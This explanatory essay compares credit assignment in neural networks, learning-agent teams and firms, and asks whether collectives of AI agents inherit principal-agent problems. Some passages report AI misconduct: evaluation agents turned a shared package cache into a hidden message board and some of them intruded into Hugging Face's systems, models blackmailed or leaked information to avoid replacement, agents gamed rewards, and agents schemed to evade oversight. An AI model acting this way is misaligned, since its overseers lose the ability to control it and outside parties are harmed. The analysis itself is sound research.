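# Credit assignment in teams of AI agents, and whether AI collectives inherit the problems of firms

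## How a neural network, a team of learning agents and a firm assign credit

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each part of a system contributed to a result, so that a learning procedure or a manager can adjust each part. When a neural network gives a wrong answer, the training program has to calculate how much to change each of its weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network). When a company loses money, its managers have to decide whether sales, production or their own planning caused the loss.

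Developers now build systems that fall between a single neural network and a firm. In an AI collective, several AI agents act and communicate to produce the output, whether or not they share weights. An agent here is a program, often built around a language model, that chooses actions to carry out a task. One agent might split a programming job into pieces, several others write the pieces, and another tests the result. Machine learning has an exact method for assigning credit inside a single network, and it takes little compute. Firms have no such method, and economists have spent decades studying the problems that result. Whether a collective resembles the network or the firm therefore affects how well it can learn and which failures its developers should expect.

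Abram Demski's essay *The Credit Assignment Problem* defines credit assignment broadly enough to cover all these cases. Someone has a task and a strategy made of interacting pieces, which may be rules, people or the units of a network. They get feedback on how the strategy is doing, as money, a reward or a measured error. Credit assignment means using that feedback to change the strategy.

### Credit over time and credit among parts

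Credit assignment is hard partly because an agent may act many times before any feedback arrives, which makes it unclear which action mattered. In Demski's example, the critical action comes at time 12 and the payoff at time 32. The gap is much longer for language-model agents. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, cites agents that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (word fragments) per attempt on a software-engineering benchmark. Such attempts typically end in one success-or-failure reward, which the simplest training methods spread evenly over everything the agent did. In a failed attempt, a wrong tool call at turn 3 therefore gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it.

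A separate problem is that when several units or agents act together, even an immediate reward does not show whose action earned it. Researchers call this structural credit assignment, and *Compatible Value Gradients for Reinforcement Learning of Continuous Deep Policies* (2015) describes it as the question of how to reward individual agents in a population for a collective result. Neuroscientists face the same problem with brains. *Learning to solve the credit assignment problem* (2019) starts from the fact that nobody knows how a neuron's contribution to a good or bad outcome determines how that neuron changes. A collective of AI agents has to assign credit both over time and among its members, but the comparison with firms is mostly about credit among members.

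### Backpropagation on two weights

Backpropagation uses calculus to assign credit among the parts of a neural network. In a network with only two weights, w1 and w2, in a chain, the input x passes through w1 and then w2, so the output is w2 × w1 × x. If x = 1, w1 = 2 and w2 = 3, the output is 6. If the target is 5, the error is 1. The loss is the number that training is meant to reduce. If it is defined as half the squared error, it is 0.5 here.

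The gradient for a weight is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises. For w2 it is the error times the value that reached w2, or 1 × 2 = 2. A change in w1 affects the output through w2, so the gradient for w1 is the error times w2 times the input, or 1 × 3 × 1 = 3. Backpropagation computes the error once, at the output, and multiplies it by each weight it crosses on the way back, so a single backward pass gives every weight its own gradient.

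Gradient descent then moves each weight a small step against its gradient. With a step size of 0.01, w1 goes from 2 to 1.97 and w2 from 3 to 2.98. The output falls to about 5.87 and the loss to about 0.38.

The gradient for w1 depends on w2. If w2 were zero, the gradient for w1 would also be zero, because changing w1 would not affect the output. The training program can read every weight and intermediate value directly, so assigning credit only requires calculation. It adjusts every weight to reduce the same loss, but training on one loss does not guarantee that the finished network will pursue one goal.

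### When the parts choose actions

Backpropagation requires knowing how a small change in each part would change the result. This is usually unknown when the parts are agents that sample actions. An agent either calls a tool or does not, so its action cannot be varied slightly to compute a derivative. The outside world, such as a compiler or a customer, returns a score but no formula for how that score would change if the agent acted slightly differently.

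Each agent can still learn by trial. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A policy gradient is a learning rule that makes actions more or less likely according to the reward that followed them. In its basic form, which Ronald Williams published in 1992 under the name REINFORCE, the change to a parameter of the policy is

step size × reward × the derivative of the log-probability of the chosen action.

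In a simple example, two agents each choose between a helpful action, which adds one point to the team's score, and a useless one, which adds nothing. Each agent starts out picking either action with equal probability, and has one parameter that makes the helpful action more likely as it rises. If the policy has the usual logistic form, the derivative is +½ when the agent picked the helpful action and −½ when it picked the useless one. Both agents receive a team reward, which is one score for the joint result, given in full to every agent. The first agent's parameter changes as follows, leaving out the step size.

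| First agent | Second agent | Team reward | Change for first agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| helpful | helpful | 2 | +1 |
| helpful | useless | 1 | +½ |
| useless | helpful | 1 | −½ |
| useless | useless | 0 | 0 |

The average change is +¼, exactly the true gradient of the expected score. In the third row, however, the rule makes the first agent's useless action more likely because the second agent earned a point at the same moment. Such errors cancel over many trials, but they grow with the size of the team. If the first agent has a hundred teammates of the same kind, the team reward is around 50, so a typical change is about 25 in either direction, while the average stays at ¼. Practitioners subtract a baseline, such as the usual score, from the reward before applying the rule. This reduces the typical change to about 2.5, which is still ten times the average.

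A local reward is a score computed separately for one agent, and it may not agree with the team's goal. If the first agent received only its own point, its parameter would rise by ½ after a helpful action and stay the same after a useless one. The average change would again be ¼, with no changes in the wrong direction. The right local reward is obvious in this toy case because the agents' points add up to the team's score. Most real tasks don't have scores that divide so easily, so someone has to invent a local measure and hope that it tracks the team's result.

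Chung (2020), in *Learning by Competition of Self-Interested Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured the difference by treating a neural network as a team of agents. Each hidden unit switched on or off at random, with a probability that it learned by policy gradient. In one condition, every unit received the same team reward. In the other, each hidden unit was rewarded for growth in its outgoing weights, which roughly reflects how heavily later units have come to rely on it. On a multiplexer task, a logic puzzle in which some input bits select which other bit to report, the average score over all of training was 0.29 with the team reward and 0.81 with local rewards. An ordinary network trained by backpropagation scored 0.84, but it had continuous units, which makes the comparison a little uneven. An approximate form of backpropagation applied to on-off units scored 0.76.

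With the team reward, performance peaked in a network a quarter of the standard size and fell as Chung added units, whereas backpropagation and local rewards both did better in larger networks. This fits the general result in *Learning to solve the credit assignment problem* that the variance of the REINFORCE estimate scales with the number of units. But Chung's local rewards follow the team's gradient only approximately, and the error grows with a unit's outgoing weights, so the rewards are least reliable for the units with the most influence.

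### Pay, promotion and monitoring

Demski compares the policy gradient to a firm that earns 100K in a quarter and gives the chief executive a fraction of it, whether or not the executive deserved a bonus. Over enough quarters, the undeserved bonuses and the missed ones would cancel out. But Demski points out that, for learning algorithms, this averaging works only if the learner keeps returning to the same situations. A firm has only four quarters a year, no two of them alike, whereas a simulated game can be run a million times.

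Managers make up for this with knowledge of the business. A company that sees low profits can check whether sales fell or production costs rose. It can trace poor sales to a fault in the product, trace the fault to a stage of the production line, and discount any part of the shortfall caused by a recession. Managers use these conclusions to decide pay, promotion and dismissal, and much of their evidence comes from monitoring.

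Besides facing a harder measurement problem, a firm depends on employees who have interests of their own and may not carry out the adjustments it chooses. The principal-agent problem is the loss that arises when someone (the principal) delegates work to an agent with different aims and private information. Here "agent" means a person or organisation acting on another's behalf, such as an employee for an employer, a lawyer for a client, or a chief executive for a board. *Pay for Performance and Beyond* (Holmström 2016), a Nobel lecture by one of the theory's founders, names two difficulties: the parties' preferences are not aligned, and the principal measures performance imperfectly. The loss requires both, because an employee who shared the firm's aims would need no incentive, and an employer who could verify the employee's choices could pay a fixed wage for the right ones.

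Moral hazard comes from actions the principal cannot observe. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016) gives the example of car insurance, where a fully insured driver may become careless and the insurer cannot observe every careless act. Hidden information concerns facts instead of actions. An applicant knows more than the employer about their own skill, and an engineer knows better than the manager how long a repair will take. When the imbalance exists before the parties sign a contract, economists call the result adverse selection. Holmström (2018), the printed version of the lecture, mentions insurance research from as early as 1971 that dealt with both problems.

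Some of the economists' remedies resemble the engineers'. Holmström and Steven Shavell showed independently in 1979 that an optimal contract ties pay to every outcome that carries information about what the agent did. A board that judges a manager by comparing the firm's share price with those of similar firms filters out luck that affected the whole industry, much as a baseline filters out the predictable part of a team's reward. Other findings have no counterpart in the two-weight network, because its weights don't choose how hard to work or which tasks to favor. In Holmström's 1982 model, the prospect of future earnings drives people early in their careers to work too hard, while older workers work too little. In 1991 he and Paul Milgrom studied jobs made up of several tasks, some hard to measure. A school that pays teachers by test scores may get less teaching of creativity and independent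 thought, so a fixed salary can be the better contract.

### Holland's economy of rules

One early line of AI research tried to put something like a market inside a single program. John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms, proposed learning classifier systems in 1976 and built the first with Judith Reitman in 1978, according to Bull's *Learning Classifier Systems*. A classifier system is a population of if-then rules. Each rule posts a message when it receives certain messages from the environment or other rules, and some messages trigger actions. A successful action may depend on a long chain of earlier rules, so the system has to strengthen those as well as the rule that triggered the action.

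Holland's solution was the bucket brigade, which he described in detail in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* (1985). Every rule has a strength that works like money. Rules whose conditions match the current messages bid in proportion to their strength, and more specific rules bid more. The highest bidders become active and pay their bids, in equal shares, to the rules whose messages activated them. On the next step, they collect payment from the rules they activate. When the environment gives a reward, the rules active at that moment split it equally.

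Suppose a rule with strength 80 bids an eighth of it. Its strength drops by 10 to 70, and if two rules supplied its messages, each gains 5. The rule ends up stronger only if it receives more than 10 from the rules that use its own messages, or from the environment. Over many repetitions, strength moves back from the reward to the earlier rules that led to it, and the program doesn't need to record the whole chain. The method is slow because credit takes about n repetitions to reach a rule n steps before the reward, unless some general rule stays active throughout and links that step to the reward.

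The scheme also let some rules profit without contributing. Holland had argued that such parasites would go broke. A parasite might post the message that a productive rule required without creating the situation in which that rule could act. The productive rule would then often stay inactive, and the parasite would get nothing back for the bid it had paid. Holland did not address the case in which the parasite and a useful rule were active together.

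*Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) attributed the failure to rules being active simultaneously. With many rules active at once, no rule has a clear claim to the reward, and any rule can profit by being active at payoff time even if its action harms the system. The paper's program, Hayek, auctioned control of the whole world to one agent at a time, who paid the previous owner and kept any reward. Transactions between agents transferred money but never created it. Hayek learned to solve almost all block-stacking problems with goal stacks 200 blocks high, while rival learning methods managed 8 at most. When auction winners were chosen by a lottery weighted by bids, instead of by highest bid, the system never got beyond six blocks. When money was allowed to leak into the economy, the agents evolved to exploit the leak instead of solving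 the problems. An internal market could therefore assign credit well, but only if its rules were strict enough that what was profitable for an agent was also useful to the system.

Other researchers had given up on assigning credit to individual rules. They kept or discarded a whole set of rules based on its overall performance, which became known as the Pittsburgh style, while Holland's approach was called the Michigan style. Demski compares the Michigan style to an organisation that promotes and fires individuals, and the Pittsburgh style to consumers who choose between whole companies and let the bad ones close.

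In Demski's reading, backpropagation made that dispute obsolete because it correctly passes credit back along chains, as the bucket brigade had attempted to do. In Holland's system, a rule made a bid that depended on its own strength and specificity, and divided it evenly among its suppliers whether or not each had made a difference. Backpropagation instead passes back the error times the weight on each link, which measures that link's actual effect on the result. A unit with no effect on the output receives a gradient of zero, so a parasite gets no credit.

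The comparison is good but slightly too generous to backpropagation, because Holland's rules either fired or did not, so he had no derivatives to work with. Later classifier systems did not use gradients either. Bull recounts that Stewart Wilson's designs of 1994 and 1995 moved toward temporal-difference learning and Q-learning, which estimate the future reward to expect from a situation or an action.

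AI agents that exchange written messages and call outside tools have the same gap in the chain, because training ordinarily cannot carry a derivative from the final score back through a sentence that one agent sampled and another read. But developers choose the agents' rewards and can inspect far more of their work than a manager sees of an employee's. Does training still adjust every agent by its effect on the common result, as in a network, or do developers, like managers, end up rewarding imperfect measures of work by agents whose aims and information differ from their own?

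## The case that AI collectives escape the problems of firms

Firms have principal-agent problems because they cannot duplicate an employee, copy out everything the employee knows or choose what the employee wants. Developers can duplicate an AI agent exactly, record everything it writes and train it toward a goal they pick, so some writers expect a collective of AI agents to behave much more like a single mind than a firm does. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), Wei Dai suggested that copies of one system aligned to one person could run far larger parts of the economy than companies own today.

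Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* develops the idea most fully. He imagines a company in which AIs that can do basically any human job fill every post, including the managers'. He is 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work. The low figure is reasonable because the argument needs four premises to be true: copies of a model share its aims, they can hand over everything they know about a task, the company can merge what each copy learns into the rest, and it can copy managers until no work goes unsupervised. If each premise independently had a 70% chance of being true, the chance of all four being true would be about 24%.

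### Shared weights and shared aims

Patel's example is Google, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot directly oversee 200,000 employees. Patel imagines replacing the company's 30,000 middle managers with copies of an "AI Sundar". He concludes that the principal-agent problem would disappear inside the firm, because every employee would work only for Google's profit and have the judgment to see what matters most. He gives no argument that identical managers would be loyal.

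Hadfield and Koh (2025) write in *An Economy of AI Agents* that employers have to monitor workers and enforce contracts because most people dislike work. Developers can "ostensibly" design an AI agent's reward to prevent shirking, which would make monitoring unnecessary. But Hadfield and Koh also compare a reward to an incomplete contract. A developer cannot write down in advance what the agent should do in every situation, so nobody can be sure what a trained agent is optimizing.

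Copies of a model have identical weights, but their behavior also depends on their instructions and on what they have read. Two copies can bargain against each other if one has instructions from a buyer and the other from a seller. Identical instructions would remove that conflict, but the copies might then agree with each other and not with their owner.

An incident in July 2026 showed that agents can readily agree on a purpose other than the one their owner gave them. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) recounts that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation discovered a shared package cache and turned it into a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages and came to share false beliefs about how the evaluation would grade them. About 700 of them then took part in an unauthorized intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company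 that hosts AI models. The rest of Patel's case depends on copies sharing their owner's aims, which is still an assumption.

### Handing over working state and merging what copies learn

A human expert who leaves a job can pass on only what they can explain or demonstrate. An AI agent's working state is a digital record that includes the files it has changed, its intermediate results and its context window, which is the text the model can take into account at one time. A second copy of the agent can load all of this and continue from the same point.

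This premise is the best established of the four, within limits. *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, an essay from August 2026, notes that the information relevant to many problems is orders of magnitude longer than a million tokens, too long for a model to take in at once. So a manager who receives the complete state of a thousand workers still has to choose what to read.

Besides copying records, Patel predicts that models in his imagined firm will exchange latent representations, the internal numbers a network computes before it produces any words, and that this would nearly eliminate miscommunication. In a footnote, he considers a possible reason to keep messages in discrete tokens, which is that a narrow channel forces the sender to compress what it knows into something useful.

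The third premise is that a central AI, which Patel calls "mega-Sundar", would learn from every customer conversation and engineering decision that its copies handled. It would do so through written summaries, latent representations or direct edits to its weights. Patel compares it to Tesla's driving software, which learns from the records of millions of drivers. A human firm can't learn from its employees' experience in these ways, and it may spend years training each replacement.

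There is some evidence that merging works. According to *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, averaging the weights of separately fine-tuned models (models trained further on a narrower set of tasks) often recovers a large fraction of their combined performance. The essay suggests a cycle in which copies diverge as they learn from their own work and then merge again. But averaging also dilutes what each copy learned. If training on sales calls moves one weight from 2.0 to 2.2 and training on repairs leaves it at 2.0, the merged weight is 2.1, which keeps half the change.

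Getting the copies to learn from their daily work is harder. Repeated updates can erase earlier knowledge, many jobs provide no reliable reward, and reinforcement learning often needs more examples than one user supplies. Agents today mostly get around this by saving notes to files and loading them later. Merging also doesn't solve the credit assignment problem, because a plain average gives a mistaken lesson the same weight as a good one. Someone still has to find out which copies learned something worth keeping.

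### Copying the managers

Human managers have little time to check their employees' work, which creates moral hazard. An extra AI manager costs only the computing power it runs on. Patel therefore imagines copies of an AI version of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, reviewing every proposed code change, answering every customer message and handling every negotiation. He thinks Google could sensibly spend $100 billion a year running the central AI Sundar.

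Cheap copies of an AI manager can give more attention to the work, but they don't add independent judgment. Suppose a manager overlooks a certain kind of flaw in 10% of cases. Two such managers whose mistakes are unrelated would both overlook it in only 1% of cases, but even a thousand copies that always make the same mistakes would all overlook it in 10%.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how alike the answers of copied language models are. They used a standard correction from survey statistics, in which N agents whose answers have correlation ρ are worth

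N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent agents. On a set of 724 hard multiple-choice questions, copies of one small model already had a correlation of about 0.97 before they communicated at all. Thirty agents are then worth 1.03 independent ones. Letting the copies debate did not help, and thirty debating copies produced no more diversity of answers than a single agent. Of the changes the researchers tested, only mixing models from different families raised the ceiling.

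Most of the models tested were small, and answering exam questions differs from supervising work. Copied managers would still catch obvious flaws. Supervisors built on different models would be better at catching subtle ones, but the company would then lose the identical weights that were supposed to guarantee common aims.

### Coordination and the size of firms

If all four premises held, AI firms could grow far beyond the size of human ones. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that companies exist because organizing work internally can be cheaper than buying every service on the market, and that they stop growing when internal coordination becomes too expensive. To Hadfield and Koh, the obstacles to unlimited growth seem intrinsic to humans but not to AI. They add that an AI firm's output generates training data, and that the firm can copy any resulting improvement to all its agents. If expertise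 also transfers between domains, one firm could spread across many industries.

Imas and colleagues turn Coase's question into a mathematical model by separating two abilities. Competence is skill at tasks such as coding or writing. Coordination is how well an agent works with others, and it covers communication, shared norms and conflicts of interest together. In their illustrative example, output per worker in a firm of m workers is

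L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^c ÷ (1+m)

where L is the firm's competence and c is the average coordination ability of its members. The exponential term is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly in a small firm and then levels off. The next term is what workers gain by building on their colleagues' output, and the final division represents the growing strain on everyone's attention.

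Output per worker peaks where the gain from dividing the work a little further, 1.75/(1+m)², equals the extra cost of coordination, (1−c)/(1+m). Solving for m gives the best size:

m = 1.75/(1−c) − 1

The human coders in the example have c = 0.75, so their best firm size is six. A coder working alone produces 3.6 units, each coder in a firm of six produces 5.0, and each coder in a firm of twelve produces 4.8. The best size is about 16 at c = 0.9 and 174 at c = 0.99. When c is 1 or more, there is no best size, because output per worker keeps rising as the firm grows.

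In the formula, the best firm size does not depend on how competent the agents are. Agents that are ten times as skilled produce ten times as much in a firm of the same size. An AI that beats every human at every task but coordinates only as well as the average human in the example still works best in groups of about seven. Most benchmarks test one agent at a time, so rapid progress on them is weak evidence about whether huge AI firms are near.

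When c exceeds 1 and the market is very large, almost all production in the model moves to firms as big as the market. When c is below 1, each firm's share shrinks toward zero as the market grows. Imas and colleagues do not present these results as forecasts. They expect regulation, competition among AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts to prevent anything so extreme in practice.

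They also give reasons why AI might cross the threshold. Copies of an AI share weights and internal representations, can pass on their complete working state, and "execute a common objective". They treat whether and when AI will cross the threshold as an empirical question, and the evidence they cite puts current systems well below it. In experiments by Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI, output grew as the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. Doubling the team multiplied output by about 1.4 to 1.6, whereas at the threshold, an exponent of 1, output would double. The estimate leaves out the value of finishing sooner, a main reason to use many agents. But agent teams also fail often on benchmark tasks, and OpenAI researchers report that agents trained together easily settle into working separately instead of dividing the labor.

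The model cannot show which of the four premises is wrong, because c combines conflicts of interest with failures of communication. A low c could mean that agents want different things, or that they want the same thing but keep losing track of each other's work. Imas and colleagues propose measuring how output scales with the number of identical copies at fixed compute per copy. That would estimate c for copies, but separating the two causes would require another experiment that varies the agents' rewards while holding their communication fixed.

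### The shareholders outside

In a footnote, Patel makes one large exception to his claim that the principal-agent problem disappears. He argues that it would get worse between shareholders and the AIs running the firm, because the AIs would know everything that happens in it and the shareholders would know roughly nothing. Directors of an ordinary company can question several managers who have different interests and may contradict one another. If every manager is a copy of the same model, questioning a second one may add very little.

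Shareholders can still observe profit. Patel borrows the writer Gwern Branwen's idea that any internal planning system needs an external measure of success, which markets supply through profits and losses. He accepts that a firm that grows too large may drift from market realities, so he doesn't think a single giant firm is inevitable.

But profit is a team reward for the entire company, so it does not show which department earned it. Patel considers giving more capital and computing power to departments that perform well, which would require a separate score for each department. Those scores would be local rewards, and departments could gain by raising their own scores at the company's expense.

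### When the agents are not copies

*Coasean economics of agent swarms* observes that AI products often combine models from several providers because one model can make up for another's weaknesses, and that large companies want to avoid depending on a single supplier. The essay also distinguishes between collectives that take instructions from one user and those that serve several users, whose instructions may conflict.

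The premise that agents share aims is the first to fail as they become less alike. Suppose a company fine-tunes one copy of a model on sales and another on cutting costs, and scores each separately. Their weights will often still be similar enough to average, and each can read the other's complete records. But the first may have learned to promise customers expensive extras that the second has learned to refuse.

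Simple merging also fails for models from different developers, because the weights of one network do not correspond to those of another. These models cannot directly use each other's internal representations either, although they can still exchange text and files. If the agents belong to competing companies, they may not even exchange files, because each company has a commercial reason to keep its data private.

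## The case that principal-agent problems return

Conflicts of interest are easy to see between agents that belong to competing companies. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that the same conflicts can arise inside a single system. In the systems they describe, an orchestrator agent divides a task, delegates the pieces to sub-agents, and combines what they return into one result.

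The argument assumes that sub-agents have information the orchestrator lacks and that they may have aims it doesn't share. Together, these conditions produce agency loss, the gap between the outcome the principal intended and the one it gets.

### What an orchestrator cannot see

Each sub-agent works from its own context window, so what it reads stays private unless the sub-agent shares it. The orchestrator usually doesn't see a sub-agent's reasoning either, and the explanation a sub-agent gives for an answer may not describe how it reached that answer. The orchestrator also can't predict a sub-agent's behavior from the model's weights, because the computations they encode are hard to reverse-engineer.

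Patel would answer that an AI worker can hand over its complete records, though no manager could take in all of them at once. Rauba and colleagues add that reading the records piece by piece doesn't solve the problem, because language models tend to lose information in long inputs and an orchestrator that checked every step would gain little from delegating. Checking the work may take a human supervisor longer than doing it.

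This premise is convincing, but Rauba and colleagues accept that private information is not a problem if the agents report truthfully and share the principal's aims. Their case therefore depends on the second premise.

### A worked example of hidden effort

*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) sets out the standard model of moral hazard, in which the agent bears the cost of its actions while the principal receives the rewards. Rauba and colleagues illustrate this with a gold mine whose owner cannot see how hard a miner works. A good result brings in $2,000 and a poor one $500. Hard work raises the chance of a good result from 1/3 to 2/3, which raises expected revenue from $1,000 to $1,500.

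Suppose that hard work costs the miner the equivalent of $30. Under a fixed wage, the miner would bear that cost and gain nothing, so they take it easy. A bonus b for a good result changes their mind only if

(2/3) × b − 30 ≥ (1/3) × b

which means that b must be at least 90. In general, the bonus has to be at least the cost of effort divided by the increase in the chance of success.

The owner pays the $90 bonus two times in three, or $60 on average, to get effort that costs the miner $30. At this mine the bonus is still worth paying. But if a good result were worth only $150 more than a poor one, hard work would add $50 to expected revenue, which is more than the miner's $30 cost but less than the owner's $60 average bonus. The owner would offer no bonus, the miner would not work hard, and the $20 net gain from hard work would be lost.

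If effort is no burden to the miner, the smallest sufficient bonus is zero. The miner is then indifferent between working and not working, so the result assumes that it does what the principal asks. That is a mild assumption for a language model trained to follow instructions. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) use a more general model and likewise find that the best incentive pay is zero if principal and agent share an objective.

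Hidden effort therefore causes no loss unless the agent has a private cost or a private aim. An aim can have the same effect as a cost. A miner who could earn $30 by spending the time on something else would need the same $90 bonus. Human workers have both costs and aims, because they get tired and have lives outside work. It's much less obvious where an AI agent would get either.

### Costs from tokens

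The closest thing to effort in a language model is the number of tokens it generates while reasoning. The developer or the customer pays for these tokens, not the model. But developers often discourage long reasoning in training by subtracting a length penalty from the reward. According to *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026), such penalties are common, and naive versions often make models perform worse.

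The technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes one in detail. The Chinese developer DeepSeek gave its model a requested effort level between 1 and 100 and deducted an amount for each reasoning token, up to a cap. The deduction per token shrank exponentially as the requested effort rose. If p(ℓ) is the chance of solving a problem after ℓ tokens, the model's expected reward is highest where

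p′(ℓ) = penalty per token

so it does best to keep reasoning until one more token adds no more to its chance of success than it costs. On MathArena Apex 2025, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the effort level from 25 to 100 increased the average response from 29,100 tokens to 86,100 and accuracy from 25.3% to 65.6%.

The penalty gives the model a reason to limit its effort, but it doesn't necessarily create a conflict with the principal. Tokens cost money, and a penalty that matched their price would give the model the same trade-off as its principal. A conflict arises when the penalty is wrong for the task. A model trained to be brief on routine coding may also be brief when an orchestrator asks it for a security review, where a missed flaw could cost far more than the extra tokens.

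Developers can also choose whom to penalize for using tokens, and when. *s³* (2026), a method for training teams of language models, penalizes the whole team, and only if it succeeds. A successful team's reward is 1 minus a penalty of up to 0.25, depending on how much of its token allowance it used. A failed team's reward is 0. Suppose that using the full allowance would raise the chance of solving a hard problem from 0 to 20%. If the 0.25 penalty applied whether or not the team succeeded, the expected reward for trying would be 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05, and the team would do better to quit. When the penalty applies only after a success, the expected reward is 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15. The scheme doesn't penalize agents individually for their own token use, although Holmström showed in 1982 that sharing a team's output can itself encourage free-riding.

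A principal can't necessarily offset a badly chosen penalty by promising the trained model a bonus. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, found that incentive wording in the prompt had no detectable effect on success across 240 runs with two models. A policy that changed the resources available to the agent raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. So for a language model, the $90 bonus is more like a reward during training than a promise in a prompt.

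If the agent belongs to another company, that company has a real cost it can cut. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, consider a customer who sees the quality of the work but not which LLM the seller ran or how many tokens it used. In their model, quality rises with the number of tokens and then levels off. The seller receives a share of the work's value and pays for the tokens, so it generates no tokens unless its share exceeds a threshold that depends on the token price.

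Suppose the threshold is 10%. In one version of the model, a seller who kept the full value would use about 2,300 tokens. The customer does best by offering a share of about 32%, and the seller then uses half as many tokens. If tokens were free, the threshold would fall to zero, like the miner's bonus. Paying by the token doesn't solve the problem, because the seller can then earn more by making the agent wordier or secretly running a cheaper model.

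### Scores for sub-tasks

Agents more often get private aims from sub-task scores, a kind of local reward, than from separate ownership. A developer may score each agent on its own piece of the work because the piece is easier to check than the whole.

Holmstrom and Milgrom explain why this can go wrong even when the score is accurate. In their model, a worker divides time among several tasks and cares only about the total amount of work. The worker is happy to work up to some limit, say 10 hours, without extra pay. Under a fixed wage, they don't mind how they divide those hours, so they follow the employer's instructions. If the employer adds even a small reward for one task, an hour on that task pays better than an hour on any other, so the worker spends all their time on it.

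One of Holmstrom and Milgrom's examples is a contractor remodeling a house. The homeowner can measure punctuality but not courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without those qualities, the best contract in the model includes no bonus for finishing on time, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk. They apply the same reasoning to people who divide their time between individual projects and teamwork. Bonuses for individual projects draw attention away from the team, where each person's contribution is harder to measure.

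A sub-agent that writes one module of a program is in a similar position. Suppose it has 10 units of attention to divide between passing its module's tests and documenting the module for the agent that will connect it to the rest. If the value to the team is the product of the two amounts, an even split produces 5 × 5 = 25. If the developer rewards only the test results, the sub-agent gets its highest score by putting all 10 units into the tests, which produces 10 × 0 = 0 for the team.

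Tasks usually compete less completely than this. If the score contains no noise, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward per unit of the measured task comes to

value of the measured task − value of the unmeasured task × amount displaced

If a unit of testing is worth 5, a unit of documentation is worth 4, and each extra unit of testing displaces half a unit of documentation, the best reward for testing is 5 − 4 × ½ = 3. Setting the reward at the full 5 would produce too much testing. If a unit of documentation were worth 12, the best reward would be −1, so the developer should discourage testing even though it is useful.

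Unlike the contractor, whose attention is limited, the sub-agent could do both tasks properly if the developer paid for enough tokens. But it has no reason to write documentation if its score depends only on tests, and a length penalty discourages it from doing so. Using both incentives together is therefore worse than using either alone.

The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) shows how developers try to manage this. The Chinese company Moonshot AI wanted to keep the orchestrator it was training from doing all the work itself, so it added a reward for creating sub-agents. An orchestrator can collect that reward by creating many sub-agents without meaningfully dividing the task, which Moonshot calls "spurious parallelism". To prevent this, Moonshot added another reward for the rate at which sub-agents finished their assigned pieces. An orchestrator could presumably raise that rate too, by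 assigning very easy pieces. Moonshot gradually reduced the weight of both rewards to zero during training, which left only the score for the overall task.

### Instructions and differences in training

Instructions can also give an agent a private payoff. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) describes a game in which an agent can either answer a question for a local reward or pay to uncover a hidden hazard in another agent's problem. In one version, the agent knew its own payoff, and its partners were scripted so that the team would succeed if and only if the agent uncovered the hazard. Helping increased the agent's own payoff only if its share of the team's reward was greater than 0.35 plus the cost of looking. At a cost of 0.10, it needed a share of more than 45%, although helping was better for the team even when the agent's share was smaller.

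OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts, never helping when its share was just below the threshold and always helping when it was just above. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 helped in 46.3% of the decisions where helping reduced its own payoff, and Claude Fable 5 helped in 97.9%. Both understood the payoffs perfectly. In some of their written explanations, they acknowledged the loss and gave priority to protecting the other agent from an unsafe choice.

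These results complicate one of Rauba and colleagues' replies to critics. Economic models assume that people maximize their own utility, but behavioral economists have shown that people often don't. Rauba and colleagues reply that the assumption fits language-model agents better, because developers explicitly train them to optimize objectives. In this game, the assumption fits Sol well but Fable poorly. The reply also leaves open which objective an agent optimizes. If developers could reliably choose that objective, they could have each agent optimize the team's.

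The differences between models create a hidden-information problem, however. An orchestrator that uses sub-agents from several developers may be unable to predict which of them will help when doing so lowers their own payoff. Whoever writes the instructions for a real team can avoid much of this problem by not giving the agents private payoffs.

### Learned goals and the evidence for them

Rauba and colleagues put most weight on goals that nobody assigned, such as self-preservation. They cite experiments that Lynch and colleagues published in 2025. Models from every developer tested sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked sensitive information when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals.

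An agent with its own goal, private information and an awareness of oversight has a reason to hide what it is doing. AI safety researchers call this scheming, and Rauba and colleagues fit it into the economists' two categories. It is moral hazard when an agent secretly works against its principal now, and adverse selection when an agent behaves well until it has won trust, which it plans to use later.

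The second comparison is looser, because adverse selection arises before a contract is signed, and AI agents don't sign contracts. Rauba and colleagues suggest treating public deployment as the equivalent of the contract. But as *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) points out, an AI agent can change after work is delegated to it, so a check made at delegation can go out of date.

A more serious objection is that the evidence for independent goals comes largely from constructed tests. Rauba and colleagues describe their settings as simulated. Researchers wrote the threat of replacement into the scenario and left the model few other options. Such tests show that models can act against their principals, but not how often a sub-agent would do so while summarizing documents or fixing a bug. Most sub-agents work on short tasks and face no such threat.

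The agents did intrude into Hugging Face's systems, but they had false beliefs about grading, so the intrusion suggests they were trying to get a good score at least as strongly as it suggests they had an independent goal.

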